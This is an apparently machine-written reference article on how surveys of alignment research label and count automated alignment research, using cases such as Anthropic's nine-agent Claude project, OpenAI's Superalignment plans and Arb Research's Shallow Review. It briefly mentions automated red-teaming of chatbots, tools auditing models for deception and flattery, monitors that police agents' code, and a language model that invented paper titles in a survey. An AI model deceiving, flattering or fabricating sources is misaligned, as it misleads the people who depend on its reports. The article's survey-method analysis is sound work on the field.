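# What counts as automated alignment research when surveys tally alignment effort

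## What do surveys of alignment research count?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Several groups publish surveys that divide the field's papers, staff or money among lines of work, and funders and researchers use the totals to look for neglected work. The totals depend on how the surveyors label the work. The label "automated alignment research", which covers research done partly by AI systems, is especially hard to apply.

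An alignment project can fit several categories, so a surveyor who allows only one label per paper has to choose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project from April 2026 in which the company set nine copies of its Claude model to work on how a weak model can train a stronger one. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results. A surveyor could file the project under "automated alignment research" because of who did the research, or under "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems that people struggle to judge, because of its subject. The page's subtitle, "Using large language models to scale scalable oversight", fits both labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the full technical account of the project in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, whose title suggests a third label.

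### Alignment research and the surveys that map it

Researchers agree roughly on what alignment is. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field's main agendas, says alignment aims to build AI systems that behave in line with human intentions and values, and it includes gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use a similar definition but add that most current work concerns behaviour alone, because scientists don't know what goals or values today's systems have, if any. They also warn that other authors use definitions that aren't equivalent to theirs.

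"Alignment research" is harder to define than "alignment". The essay *Defining alignment research* calls the concept confused because "aligned" and "capable" primarily describe AI systems and only awkwardly describe research. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both better behaved and more useful, so it could be classed as either alignment or capabilities research. Any total therefore has an unclear boundary, even before anyone argues about how to categorize the work within it.

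A landscape survey lists or counts the work in a field and divides it among agendas, each a line of research with a shared method, aim or community. One of the more detailed surveys is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* explains how the team made it. They collected links to papers and posts over the year, used language models to filter them and suggest an agenda for each, and then went through the links again by hand because the automatic pass had systematically missed things. The raw scrape had more than 2,000 links, and the review includes about 700 of them. The reviewers drafted a list of agendas from the previous year's list and their own expertise, then split and merged entries as they went, ending with about 70.

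Those 70 agendas vary in how coherent they are. The reviewers put Anthropic's "circuits" programme, which traces the computations inside a model, at the coherent end and "iterative alignment" at the other. Iterative alignment is enormous and has no leader, and its contributors may not think of themselves as belonging to anything. The reviewers also let a person or a paper appear under several agendas, so they avoid the choice that a one-label survey has to make about the Claude project. But this means that nobody can get the size of the field by adding up the agendas.

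A typical entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, such as *Pragmatic interpretability*, has a short description, an explanation of how the work is supposed to reduce risk, some names, and an estimate of how many people work on it. Other surveys do less counting. The Singapore Consensus groups research topics into four broad areas and picks out priorities. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists topics and cautions that the detail on each mostly reflects its author's familiarity with it, so the length of an entry is not a measure of research effort.

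Nearly all of these surveys depend on what researchers publish. Arb Research uses only public information and says its figures are therefore off by some unknown amount. This matters a good deal for counting automated research, because AI companies do much of theirs internally.

### Automated alignment research and its four neighbours

Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems carry out steps such as proposing ideas, running experiments or analysing results. People disagree about how many of these steps the AI must carry out before the label fits. The usual argument for pursuing it concerns speed. *Can we safely automate alignment research* warns that AI labour could massively accelerate the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on scarce, slow humans.

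Four other kinds of work border on it closely enough that surveyors can reasonably file them either way.

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Similarly, a homeowner who knows nothing about wiring might pay a second electrician to find fault with the first one's work. The term's meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The 2016 definition also includes methods that only save human time on tasks people can judge well.

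Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and measuring how far it surpasses the weaker model. Similarly, a gifted child who learns chess from a parent who is a mediocre player can pick up the idea of the game and soon win. Researchers use the weak model as a stand-in for people and the strong model as a stand-in for a future system smarter than people.

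In AI-run interpretability, AI systems form or test explanations of what happens inside a model. For example, if a bank's loan-screening model rejects an applicant, an AI system might examine the model's internal signals, guess that one of them tracks the applicant's postcode, and alter that signal to see whether the decision changes.

Automated red-teaming means using AI systems to search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves badly. For example, a shop could have one model write thousands of complaints to its customer-service chatbot until one gets the chatbot to promise a refund it has no authority to give. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* mentions Petri, an Anthropic tool in this area that automatically audits models and quantifies failures such as deception and flattery.

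An AI system does the research by definition in the last two kinds, but it doesn't have to in the first two. People can study scalable oversight or weak-to-strong generalization without using AI to do any of the research.

### Five units of effort

After surveyors settle the labels, they have to decide what to count. There are at least five options: papers, people, money, computing and AI working hours. The figures in Wen and colleagues' report measure the Claude project in all five.

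| Unit | Reading for the Claude project |
|---|---|
| Papers | One technical report, plus a company summary of it |
| People | Five authors |
| Money | About $18,000 for computing and model use, salaries not included |
| Computing | Part of that $18,000 |
| AI working hours | 800 hours, spread over nine agents |

Of the things surveys count, papers are the easiest to collect, but they vary the most in how much work they represent. A two-week experiment and a three-year programme can each yield one paper, and a careless surveyor scraping papers would count the Claude project twice, once for each write-up.

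Surveyors generally count people in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of part-time work, such as two researchers who each spend half their week on a topic. These counts are less exact than they sound. In a discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, its author explains that often only some of the staff at non-technical organisations work on AI safety, so the author guessed the fraction for each organisation and may have guessed too high in some cases. Counting the names on a report would also overstate FTEs, since authors have other projects.

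A spending figure covers both salaries and equipment, but surveyors can't always get one, and Arb Research doesn't collate public funding figures at all. Computing is even harder to see from outside a company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking researcher headcount, the distribution of computing and the capital share of research spending (roughly, the part that goes on machines instead of wages) as separate measures, because no single measure tracks automation perfectly and several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, if a company replaces staff with machines, the headcount falls even though the work continues.

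AI working hours are the newest unit and the one most likely to distort a total. Wen and colleagues' 800 agent-hours come to 100 eight-hour days, while two of the researchers spent seven days each, or 14 person-days, tuning earlier methods by hand. If an agent's day counts the same as a person's, the agents put in about seven times as much effort. But the two are probably not equivalent. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without giving each a different starting point, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, so their work amounted to much less than nine independent lines of inquiry. The agent-hours also leave out the human work of building a test that the agents could not easily cheat.

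The problem gets worse at the scale of a whole company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation as of mid-August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 5.7 by November. A surveyor who added agent-days to human days would conclude that effort per researcher had grown by more than 60% in about three months, with no new hires. Pistillo and colleagues warn that measures of this kind risk recording quantity over quality, and OpenAI says that easily gathered indicators are hard to interpret because their relationship to research progress is uncertain. Arb Research leaves AIs out of its table comparing the share of staff who work on safety at the large AI companies, with the heading note "Not counting the AIs".

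These units have no accepted conversion rates. Wen and colleagues' costs work out to about $22 per agent-hour, but that figure is for one project with one model, and it doesn't show how many agent-hours equal an hour of a good researcher's time. A survey that counts papers and a survey that counts FTEs can therefore rank the same two agendas in opposite orders even if neither has made a mistake.

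### Why people want the totals

Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives. It is used as a guide to how much extra work on the problem would achieve, assuming that early contributors pick up the easiest gains. On that assumption, the tenth researcher adds more than the thousandth, other things being equal.

Funders can use surveys of alignment research to decide where to give. The research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned a landscape analysis from Dickens to find neglected opportunities. According to the analysis's summary, the field needs repeated scans of where money and talent are concentrated and where the next dollar or FTE would most reduce risk. Funders also pay for surveys. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research shallow review of AI safety research* records a recommended grant of $5,000 towards an updated version of Arb Research's 2023 review. Surveys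 can also help researchers decide what to work on, since someone choosing a first project may well prefer an agenda with ten people to one with three hundred.

If a surveyor counts the Claude project and everything like it as scalable oversight, automated alignment research looks more neglected than it is, and a funder may pay for work that is already being done under scalable oversight. If the surveyor counts it all as automated alignment research instead, scalable oversight looks understaffed.

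### Narrow, middle and broad counts

Much of the disagreement is about how much of the research an AI system has to do for the work to count as automated. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of AI research tasks, uses six phases, which OpenAI lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI also rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises.

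Three counts follow from this. They are working definitions for this reference and don't come from any of the surveys.

The narrow count includes only work in which AI systems carry out most of a research cycle. The Claude project qualifies because people chose the problem and the measure of success, and the agents did most of the rest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also qualifies because its agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it and posted the results.

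The middle count also includes work in which AI systems carry out one substantial research step, such as a study that people designed and wrote up but in which an AI auditor ran and scored all the tests. The size of this count depends heavily on what qualifies as "substantial". Pistillo and colleagues relay Anthropic's estimates that AI reaches at least level 3 in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, and that it "leads", which is level 4, in 26%. Those figures cover all of the company's AI research, not only alignment. Still, a level 3 threshold would probably include almost everything such a company produces, so the count would not be very informative. Level 4 on at least one step is closer to the ordinary meaning of "carry out".

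The broad count adds human research meant to make automated alignment researchers possible or trustworthy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines how a programme of automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the AI systems weren't trying to deceive anyone. Its subject puts it in the broad count, whether or not an AI system helped to write it. It also names scalable oversight as one of two leading candidates for training research agents to do tasks that people are bad at judging, so a surveyor has reason to include a good deal of scalable oversight research too. How much depends on each project's purpose, which authors don't always state.

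## Why does the same work fit two labels?

"Interpretability" describes the problem that a project studies, while "automated alignment research" describes who, or what, does the studying, so a project can fit both labels without being misclassified. In the same way, a cookbook by a woman belongs on both shelves in a bookshop that has one for cookery and another for women authors.

Some researchers also use "automated alignment research" for human work that prepares the way for AI researchers. There are therefore three tests a surveyor could apply before using the label:

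- **Performer:** AI systems carry out research steps.
- **Purpose:** the researchers want to make automated alignment researchers possible or trustworthy.
- **Problem studied:** the subject is automated alignment research itself, such as how good it is or how its mistakes escape notice.

The narrow and middle counts both apply the performer test, but the narrow count sets a higher threshold. The broad count adds the purpose test. The four disputed kinds of work get different results on the two tests.

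| Kind of work | Performer | Purpose | Problem studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Not necessarily | Often | Only if the task under supervision is alignment research |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Not necessarily | Often | No: learning from a weaker teacher |
| AI-run interpretability | Yes | Sometimes | No: the inner workings of models |
| Automated red-teaming | Yes | Sometimes | No: bad behaviour |

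The last column shows why each of the four kinds has its own heading. In the first two columns, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization tend to pass the purpose test and fail the performer test, while the other two kinds tend to do the reverse. So a surveyor who replaces the performer test with the purpose test gets a different set of papers, though it may be the same size.

The purpose test is also the hardest to apply, because different teams can run the same experiment for different reasons. Suppose two teams each test whether a debate between two models helps a judge spot errors. One team wants to check research papers written by AI, and the other wants a cheaper way to train a customer-service chatbot. Only the first team's paper passes, and only if the team states its purpose.

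### OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023

Two OpenAI documents, written less than a year apart, categorize the same kinds of work differently. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) lists three pillars: training AI systems using human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. The second pillar is scalable oversight, though the document doesn't use that phrase. In one example, OpenAI trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who had the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The third pillar was still mostly an intention, because OpenAI thought its models weren't yet capable enough to serve as research assistants.

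A surveyor could reasonably put the second pillar, AI-assisted evaluation, and the third, automated alignment research, under separate headings, but the argument for the third depends on the second. OpenAI expected its human researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing alignment research done by AI systems, and it believed that reviewing such research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI help. Better tools for AI-assisted evaluation would therefore also make automated research more practical. Interpretability and robustness are not among the pillars, and OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its plan underemphasizes both.

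OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published that July, announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with four years to solve the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. Here the automated researcher moves to the top: "Our goal is to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher." Nearly everything else becomes a means to that goal. To align the first such researcher, OpenAI said, it would need to do three things:

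1. Develop a scalable training method. This covers scalable oversight, and also "generalization", meaning how models extend human oversight to tasks that people can't supervise.
2. Validate the resulting model, by automating the search for problematic behaviour and for problematic internals. OpenAI labels the first "robustness" and the second "automated interpretability".
3. Stress-test the whole process, by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the techniques detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

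The announcement covers all four disputed kinds of work, although it doesn't use the term "weak-to-strong generalization". The team published its weak-to-strong experiments that December.

A reader following the 2022 document would list AI-assisted evaluation as a separate category alongside automated alignment research, and would probably leave out interpretability and red-teaming. The 2023 document sorts work by purpose, so a reader following it could put the team's entire programme under automated alignment research. That includes the third item, in which people deliberately train bad models, though few would call this automated research at first glance.

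In a podcast interview the same month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the plan in two stages. The team would first train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. The second stage is automated alignment research under any definition. The first is largely human work, and it was the only stage the team could have been working on in 2023. Much of the disagreement over labels is about whether the first stage should also be called automated alignment research.

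### What became of the team and the plan

The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and that OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. OpenAI described the change more gently, saying it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) adds that the change had begun weeks earlier.

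A survey that counted by team in April 2024 would have found a 25-person group whose stated goal was automated alignment research. The same survey in June would have found no such group, even if some of the 25 people were still doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

Counting by computing power would have caused a different error. OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to that. One of them said nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. If these accounts are right, a survey that recorded the pledge as spending would have overstated the team's resources.

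Leike went to Anthropic and announced that the new team there would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", in a post quoted in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). Within 21 months, Leike had co-written one plan that kept AI-assisted evaluation and automated research apart, co-written a second that made oversight a means to the automated researcher, and then listed oversight and automated research as parallel topics again. These descriptions needn't conflict, because the 2023 plan groups work by purpose and the job announcement groups it by daily activity. But a surveyor who takes labels from researchers' own descriptions will get different answers from the same researcher.

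The plan continued after the team ended, with a wider scope. OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI has already reached its intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

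Alignment is still part of OpenAI's aim. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes that OpenAI is holding back from a special push on mathematics research because automated alignment research and AI self-improvement are more urgent. But OpenAI is no longer building specifically an alignment researcher. It is building an automated AI researcher, which it says "can also be" an alignment researcher.

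That change makes the purpose test much less useful. In 2023, work towards OpenAI's automated researcher had an alignment purpose by definition. In 2026, an engineer who makes the general automated researcher more reliable is helping with both alignment and the development of more capable models. A surveyor must either count all such work, which includes a lot of ordinary AI development, or guess what share of it is alignment. Pachocki suggests that alignment and general AI work may not separate cleanly, since OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined" with general AI progress.

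### Carlsmith's account

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes the fullest argument for treating these kinds of work as parts of one project. Its milestone is an AI system that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The essay calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a phrase it takes from Leike.

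The argument for building an alignment MVP first is that doing so can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People might be able to build only the MVP unaided, and it could then help them with the rest.

Carlsmith thinks making an automated alignment researcher trustworthy is probably much easier than aligning a very powerful AI system in general, though he grants that others could dispute this. OpenAI was less confident in its 2022 document, which listed as a limitation that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. If that worry is right, the two tasks are about equally hard, and the purpose test would count most of the field as automated alignment research.

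The main obstacle in the essay is evaluation, because it is hard to automate work reliably if nobody can tell good work from bad. One can evaluate research by examining the output or the process that produced it. For instance, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the equations, or find out who wrote it and how careful they usually are. Scalable oversight strengthens the first approach by using AI systems to help people judge the output. Interpretability and the study of generalization strengthen the second by giving evidence about whether the AI researcher is honestly trying. Each of these three areas therefore has a more specific role than it had in OpenAI's 2023 list, and there is a stronger reason to count it as part of automated alignment research.

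The same account provides an argument against counting scalable oversight papers. Developers who want to automate capabilities research have to evaluate that research too, and Carlsmith calls scalable oversight "clearly central" to capabilities research in this sense. A method that people need for automating almost any difficult work isn't specific to automating alignment research. So even if scalable oversight is useful for automating alignment research, a given paper on it wasn't necessarily written for that purpose.

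Carlsmith also splits alignment research into empirical and conceptual work. Experiments can test empirical work, as they do in biology or physics. Conceptual work includes threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet, and people evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing about it. They have a weaker record of evaluating this kind of work, as the persistent disagreements in philosophy and futurism suggest, so Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical work.

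Scalable oversight includes both conceptual and empirical work. The essay classes the 2018 proposals for AI debate and iterated amplification (roughly, building up a strong evaluator from many small steps of AI assistance) as conceptual, because nobody could test them properly at the time. Later experiments on scalable oversight are empirical. Improving weak-to-strong generalization is easier still to evaluate, because a single number measures success, which is partly why Anthropic picked that problem for its nine Claude agents.

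If Carlsmith is right, AI systems will take over the easily scored parts of each agenda first. The performer test will then give an unrepresentative sample of the field, with many weak-to-strong experiments and few new threat models.

Under the essay's plan, automated researchers would begin with empirical work, including many experiments on scalable oversight and interpretability. This work would produce better evaluation tools, which would help people check conceptual research done by AI and so automate that too. Scalable oversight is therefore both a way to make automated researchers trustworthy and a topic they would work on.

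Anthropic's Claude project is a small example of the loop, because the company hopes better weak-to-strong methods could help train future agents to judge research that has no clear score. The project passes the performer and purpose tests. It arguably passes the third test too, because Anthropic's staff were studying whether Claude could do alignment research, even though Claude itself was studying something else.

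### The other meaning of "automated alignment"

All of this assumes that "automated" refers to the research. In another part of the literature it refers to the training. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, survey methods for aligning language models with minimal human intervention. The usual approach has people write model answers or say which of two answers they prefer, which is expensive and gets harder as models overtake the people judging them. Automated alignment in this sense replaces those human judgments with a training signal from somewhere else. Cao and colleagues sort the methods by where the signal comes from:

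- **Inductive bias:** the model improves using its own output, for example by criticising and revising its answers.
- **Behaviour imitation:** the model copies another model.
- **Model feedback:** another model scores or comments on the answers.
- **Environment feedback:** the signal comes from outside, for example from software tools or public opinion.

None of these requires an AI system to do research. Suppose a company has a model grade a million chatbot answers for honesty and trains the chatbot on the grades. That is automated alignment in Cao and colleagues' sense, but people chose the method, ran the study and interpreted the results. If an AI agent came up with a new way of grading, tested it against the old one and reported which worked better, that would be automated alignment research, because the agent would be producing findings rather than training data.

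The meaning of "alignment" also shifts a little. Cao and colleagues use the word for the whole stage of training that follows a model's initial training, and they expect this stage to make models more helpful. Their usage includes much work that an alignment survey might otherwise leave out. Automation is already common in this kind of work. According to Pachocki, an AI system usually evaluates the model's behaviour in one of the two main approaches to alignment training. A survey that accepted the broader meaning could therefore end up counting the routine training of most commercial chatbots.

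Weak-to-strong generalization can be called "automated alignment" for two different reasons. Cao and colleagues classify it as behaviour imitation, because a weaker model replaces the human supervisor. In OpenAI's 2023 plan, the study of generalization falls under building an automated researcher, because it would help align one. Two surveyors could therefore both apply the label to a weak-to-strong paper and mean different things by it.

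A keyword search can't tell the meanings apart. The table shows what happens if someone searches six titles for the exact phrase "automated alignment".

| Source | Title | Match? | Meaning of "automated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* | Yes | Training |
| Bowkis and colleagues | *Automated alignment is harder than you think* | Yes | Research |
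| Anthropic | *Automated Alignment Researchers* | Yes | Research |
| Carlsmith | *Can we safely automate alignment research* | No | Research |
| Wen and colleagues | *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* | No | Research |
| Chen and colleagues | *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* | No | Research |

The search returns three titles, one with the wrong meaning, and misses three of the five that concern AI systems doing alignment research. Adding "research" to the phrase excludes Cao and colleagues' survey, but also Bowkis and colleagues' paper. Searching the full text would find more of the right papers, along with every paper that cites the survey. Six titles are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that somebody has to read at least the abstracts.

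Even reading a paper won't always settle which label fits. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, uses "automated alignment" to mean that AI agents do the research. But those agents research how to train models out of failures such as deception and flattery, which is the subject of Cao and colleagues' survey. (The paper also goes by the title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, so a search by title could count it twice.)

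The experiment's rules partly separate the two meanings. An agent may not train the target model on data distilled from itself or any frontier model, or use a larger model to generate data, and a monitor reads the code to enforce this. These rules exclude the most obvious form of behaviour imitation, in which a strong model teaches a weaker one. But as Chen and colleagues describe them, they seem to allow a method in which the target model learns from its own revised answers. If an agent came up with such a method, the work would be automated alignment in both senses.

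## Where do existing surveys file this work?

Automated alignment research rarely has its own heading in surveys of the field. Surveyors put most of it under other headings, and they disagree about which ones. They disagree partly because they use different categories, but also because they look for papers in different places and differ on whether a paper can have more than one label.

### Arb Research's Shallow Review, 2023 to 2025

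The Shallow Review has come out every year since 2023, and its treatment of automated alignment research has changed each time.

The 2023 edition sorted work into four groups: understanding existing models, controlling them, theory, and "Make AI solve it". The last group included OpenAI's Superalignment team, which planned to build an automated alignment researcher. It also had a subheading for scalable oversight and an entry on "cyborgism", in which people do alignment research with language models rather than handing it over to autonomous agents. Red-teaming and interpretability came under understanding existing models.

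The reviewers listed any agenda they had heard of that at least one person had worked on recently, and they warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. They assigned each piece of work to one cluster and cross-referenced overlaps. They admitted that scalable oversight was hard to separate from the more ambitious kind of interpretability, which tries to reconstruct everything a model has learned.

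The 2024 contents list included "Automated Alignment Research" under scalable oversight, next to OpenAI's Superalignment. Weak-to-strong generalization, which had no entry in 2023, was also listed there. OpenAI had already disbanded the Superalignment team, and a reader questioned the listing because they had seen no new work from OpenAI towards an automated alignment researcher. Another commenter replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science group was continuing the work in some form and that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda.

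By 2025, the headings for automated alignment research, scalable oversight and cyborgism were gone, at least among agendas with public output that year. Arb Research explains that its agendas are now less "charisma-based" and more about the type of solution, which counts against an entry that owed its place to one famous team. The reviewers also note that Superalignment has no named successor at OpenAI. Someone comparing the two editions could easily mistake the reorganised list for evidence that automated alignment research had stopped.

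The "Make AI solve it" group survives, and the review's page *Make AI solve it* lists five agendas in it, with between two and eight papers each:

- **Weak-to-strong generalization**
- **Supervising AIs improving AIs:** researchers build ways to track how a model's behaviour drifts when AI systems help to train other AI systems.
- **AI explanations of AIs:** researchers build AI tools that explain other AI systems, for example by describing what sets off a given neuron. This seems to be the 2024 entry for the research lab Transluce under a new name.
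- **Debate:** AI systems argue with each other so that a judge can get trustworthy answers from debaters that aren't trustworthy.
- **LLM introspection training:** a language model learns to predict what interpretability tools would find inside it.

Despite its name, the group omits some work in which AI does the solving. The agenda "Black-box make-AI-solve-it", about using existing models to improve and align further models, is in a different branch, under iterative alignment. It has 12 outputs, more than any of the five agendas above. "Synthetic data for alignment", in which models generate critiques and preferences for training, is under "Better data". Both mostly concern automated training, in Cao and colleagues' sense, which is a reason to separate them from automated research, but the group does include weak-to-strong generalization, which is also a training method.

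Automated red-teaming appears in two places. "Various Redteams", under evaluations, covers attacks on current models, including those that use automated tools. "AI explanations of AIs" includes an agent that searches frontier models for a specified behaviour, which is automated red-teaming by most definitions. Studies of how well AI systems do research could go under a third agenda, "Autonomy evals", which covers tests for dangerous autonomous abilities such as speeding up AI research.

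The phrase "automated alignment research" still appears once, as a "See also" in the entry on "Neglected Approaches". That agenda, associated with the company AE Studio, looks for promising alignment ideas others have overlooked.

The labelling rule also changed, from one heading per piece of work in 2023 to several in 2025, so the two editions are hard to compare even where their headings match.

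The 2025 team searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and collected all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI, conference pages and a year of Twitter posts. A company report on automated research that used none of the three search terms could be found only through the researcher list or one of these other sources. The final review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. (The raw scrape had 700; the team presumably added the rest by hand.) The reviewers attribute the increase partly to growth in the field and partly to having looked harder.

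The team spent only about two hours on each entry. Ten friends read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. Errors still got through in the "Neglected Approaches" entry. A reader from AE Studio reported that its three listed outputs had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which doesn't seem to exist, and its link was an obvious placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the text and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

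The reviewers say they wrote the review themselves and used language models only for narrow tasks. One of those tasks was extracting details such as titles from links, which may have caused the error. The error barely affects a count, because the three links are real and still make three outputs. It matters more to anyone who searches the review's data by title, because the real titles are missing.

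### The 2024 study of three AI companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Its data on the companies is now out of date, but its labelling rule is the clearest example of the one-label approach.

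They collected papers by going through the companies' websites by hand and by running a program to find arXiv papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies. They then read each paper's title and abstract and put it in one of 11 categories, choosing the best fit if several applied. They also got a second opinion from a language model and sometimes changed their minds as a result.

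The largest category, with 31 of the 80 papers, was "Enhancing human feedback", which covers better ways to use human preferences in training when people might struggle to judge an AI system's output. It includes debate, iterated amplification, and learning from human or AI ratings of a model's answers. Delaney and colleagues treat weak-to-strong generalization as a form of learning from AI ratings.

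A routine paper about making a chatbot more polite and a paper about supervising superhuman AI could get the same label. Categories this wide make the one-label rule easier to apply, because fewer papers fall on a boundary, but they hide distinctions that matter for automated alignment research. None of the 11 categories was specifically for automated alignment research or red-teaming. A paper on automated red-teaming would most naturally have gone under robustness or safety evaluations, and one on AI-run interpretability under "Mechanistic interpretability", the study of a model's inner workings.

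The first version of the study had 61 papers because faulty code had excluded some of the arXiv papers. Delaney and colleagues published a correction in September 2024 that brought the total to 80, so the error had left out nearly a quarter of the final dataset. Nobody could have noticed this from the categories alone, since the percentages still added up.

After the correction, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the study had still missed about half of Google DeepMind's output on mechanistic interpretability. He was commenting on a post about the study (Stein-Perlman, 2024, in *IAPS*). Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website. The team decided not to add them, because adding papers for one company after a complaint would have been inconsistent.

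Conmy also pointed to DeepMind blog posts that were about as substantial as some of Anthropic's "Circuit Updates". The study counted only the updates, because Anthropic's website calls them papers and DeepMind's doesn't call the posts that. Delaney preferred to accept each company's own definition of a paper instead of judging every case. The rule is defensible, but it lets a company increase its count by changing a label on its website. This matters for automated alignment research, since Anthropic has published some of its main results on the subject as web pages.

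A paper's label can depend a lot on who assigns it. One paper was about "prover-verifier games", in which a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The language model classified it as mechanistic interpretability, and Delaney's team moved it to "Enhancing human feedback". Scalable oversight would arguably have described it better than either, but it wasn't one of the available categories.

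Conmy complained that the team had interpreted "Enhancing human feedback" so broadly that it included basically any paper on later-stage training that mentioned aligning something. That may be an exaggeration, but it is consistent with the category's 39% share.

### A language model sorts the conference papers

The AI Safety Research Tracker (2026) is a much larger dataset and relies much less on human judgement. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards, and the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read every title and abstract. The 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS.

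The model first classifies each paper as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigns each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 subdomains and scores how central safety is to the paper on a seven-point scale.

The 17 subdomains don't include automated alignment research. Scalable oversight, interpretability and red-teaming each have a subdomain, but weak-to-strong generalization doesn't and would probably go under scalable oversight or "alignment training". The model can't record that an AI system did the work, even when the abstract makes this clear. If an AI agent finds and tests explanations of a model's internals, the paper counts as interpretability, just as it would if people had done the work by hand.

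The first step may also lose relevant papers. Explainability papers can go to the truthfulness and reliability class, so a paper on AI-written explanations of a model's behaviour could drop out before it is assigned a subdomain. The tracker's makers acknowledge that the boundaries between safety and the neighbouring classes are fuzzy. They publish the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can check individual decisions, which isn't possible with most surveys. They estimate that they missed about 10% of the links between papers and organisations, but their write-up gives no similar figure for wrong subdomains.

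The tracker's source is a bigger problem for this topic, because it counts only papers accepted for a conference's main programme, leaving out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts. Its makers say that much safety research appears in those places, and they present the data as a picture of how safety fits into wider AI research, not a census of the safety field. Wen and colleagues' report on the nine Claude agents would count only if a conference accepted a version of it for its main programme, and then only as one paper on scalable oversight or training.

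### A topic list and a yes-or-no test

Plaut's 2025 taxonomy has no counts. Plaut, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, based it on personal knowledge and asked readers to suggest changes. It sorts topics rather than papers, so it needs no rule for papers that fit two headings.

The survey doesn't list automated alignment research as a topic. Its examples of scalable oversight are debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling (training models to help people evaluate other models) and weak-to-strong generalization. Interpretability has several entries, but none is specifically for AI-run work. Automated red-teaming is named as an example under "Red-teaming", next to the detection of dangerous capabilities.

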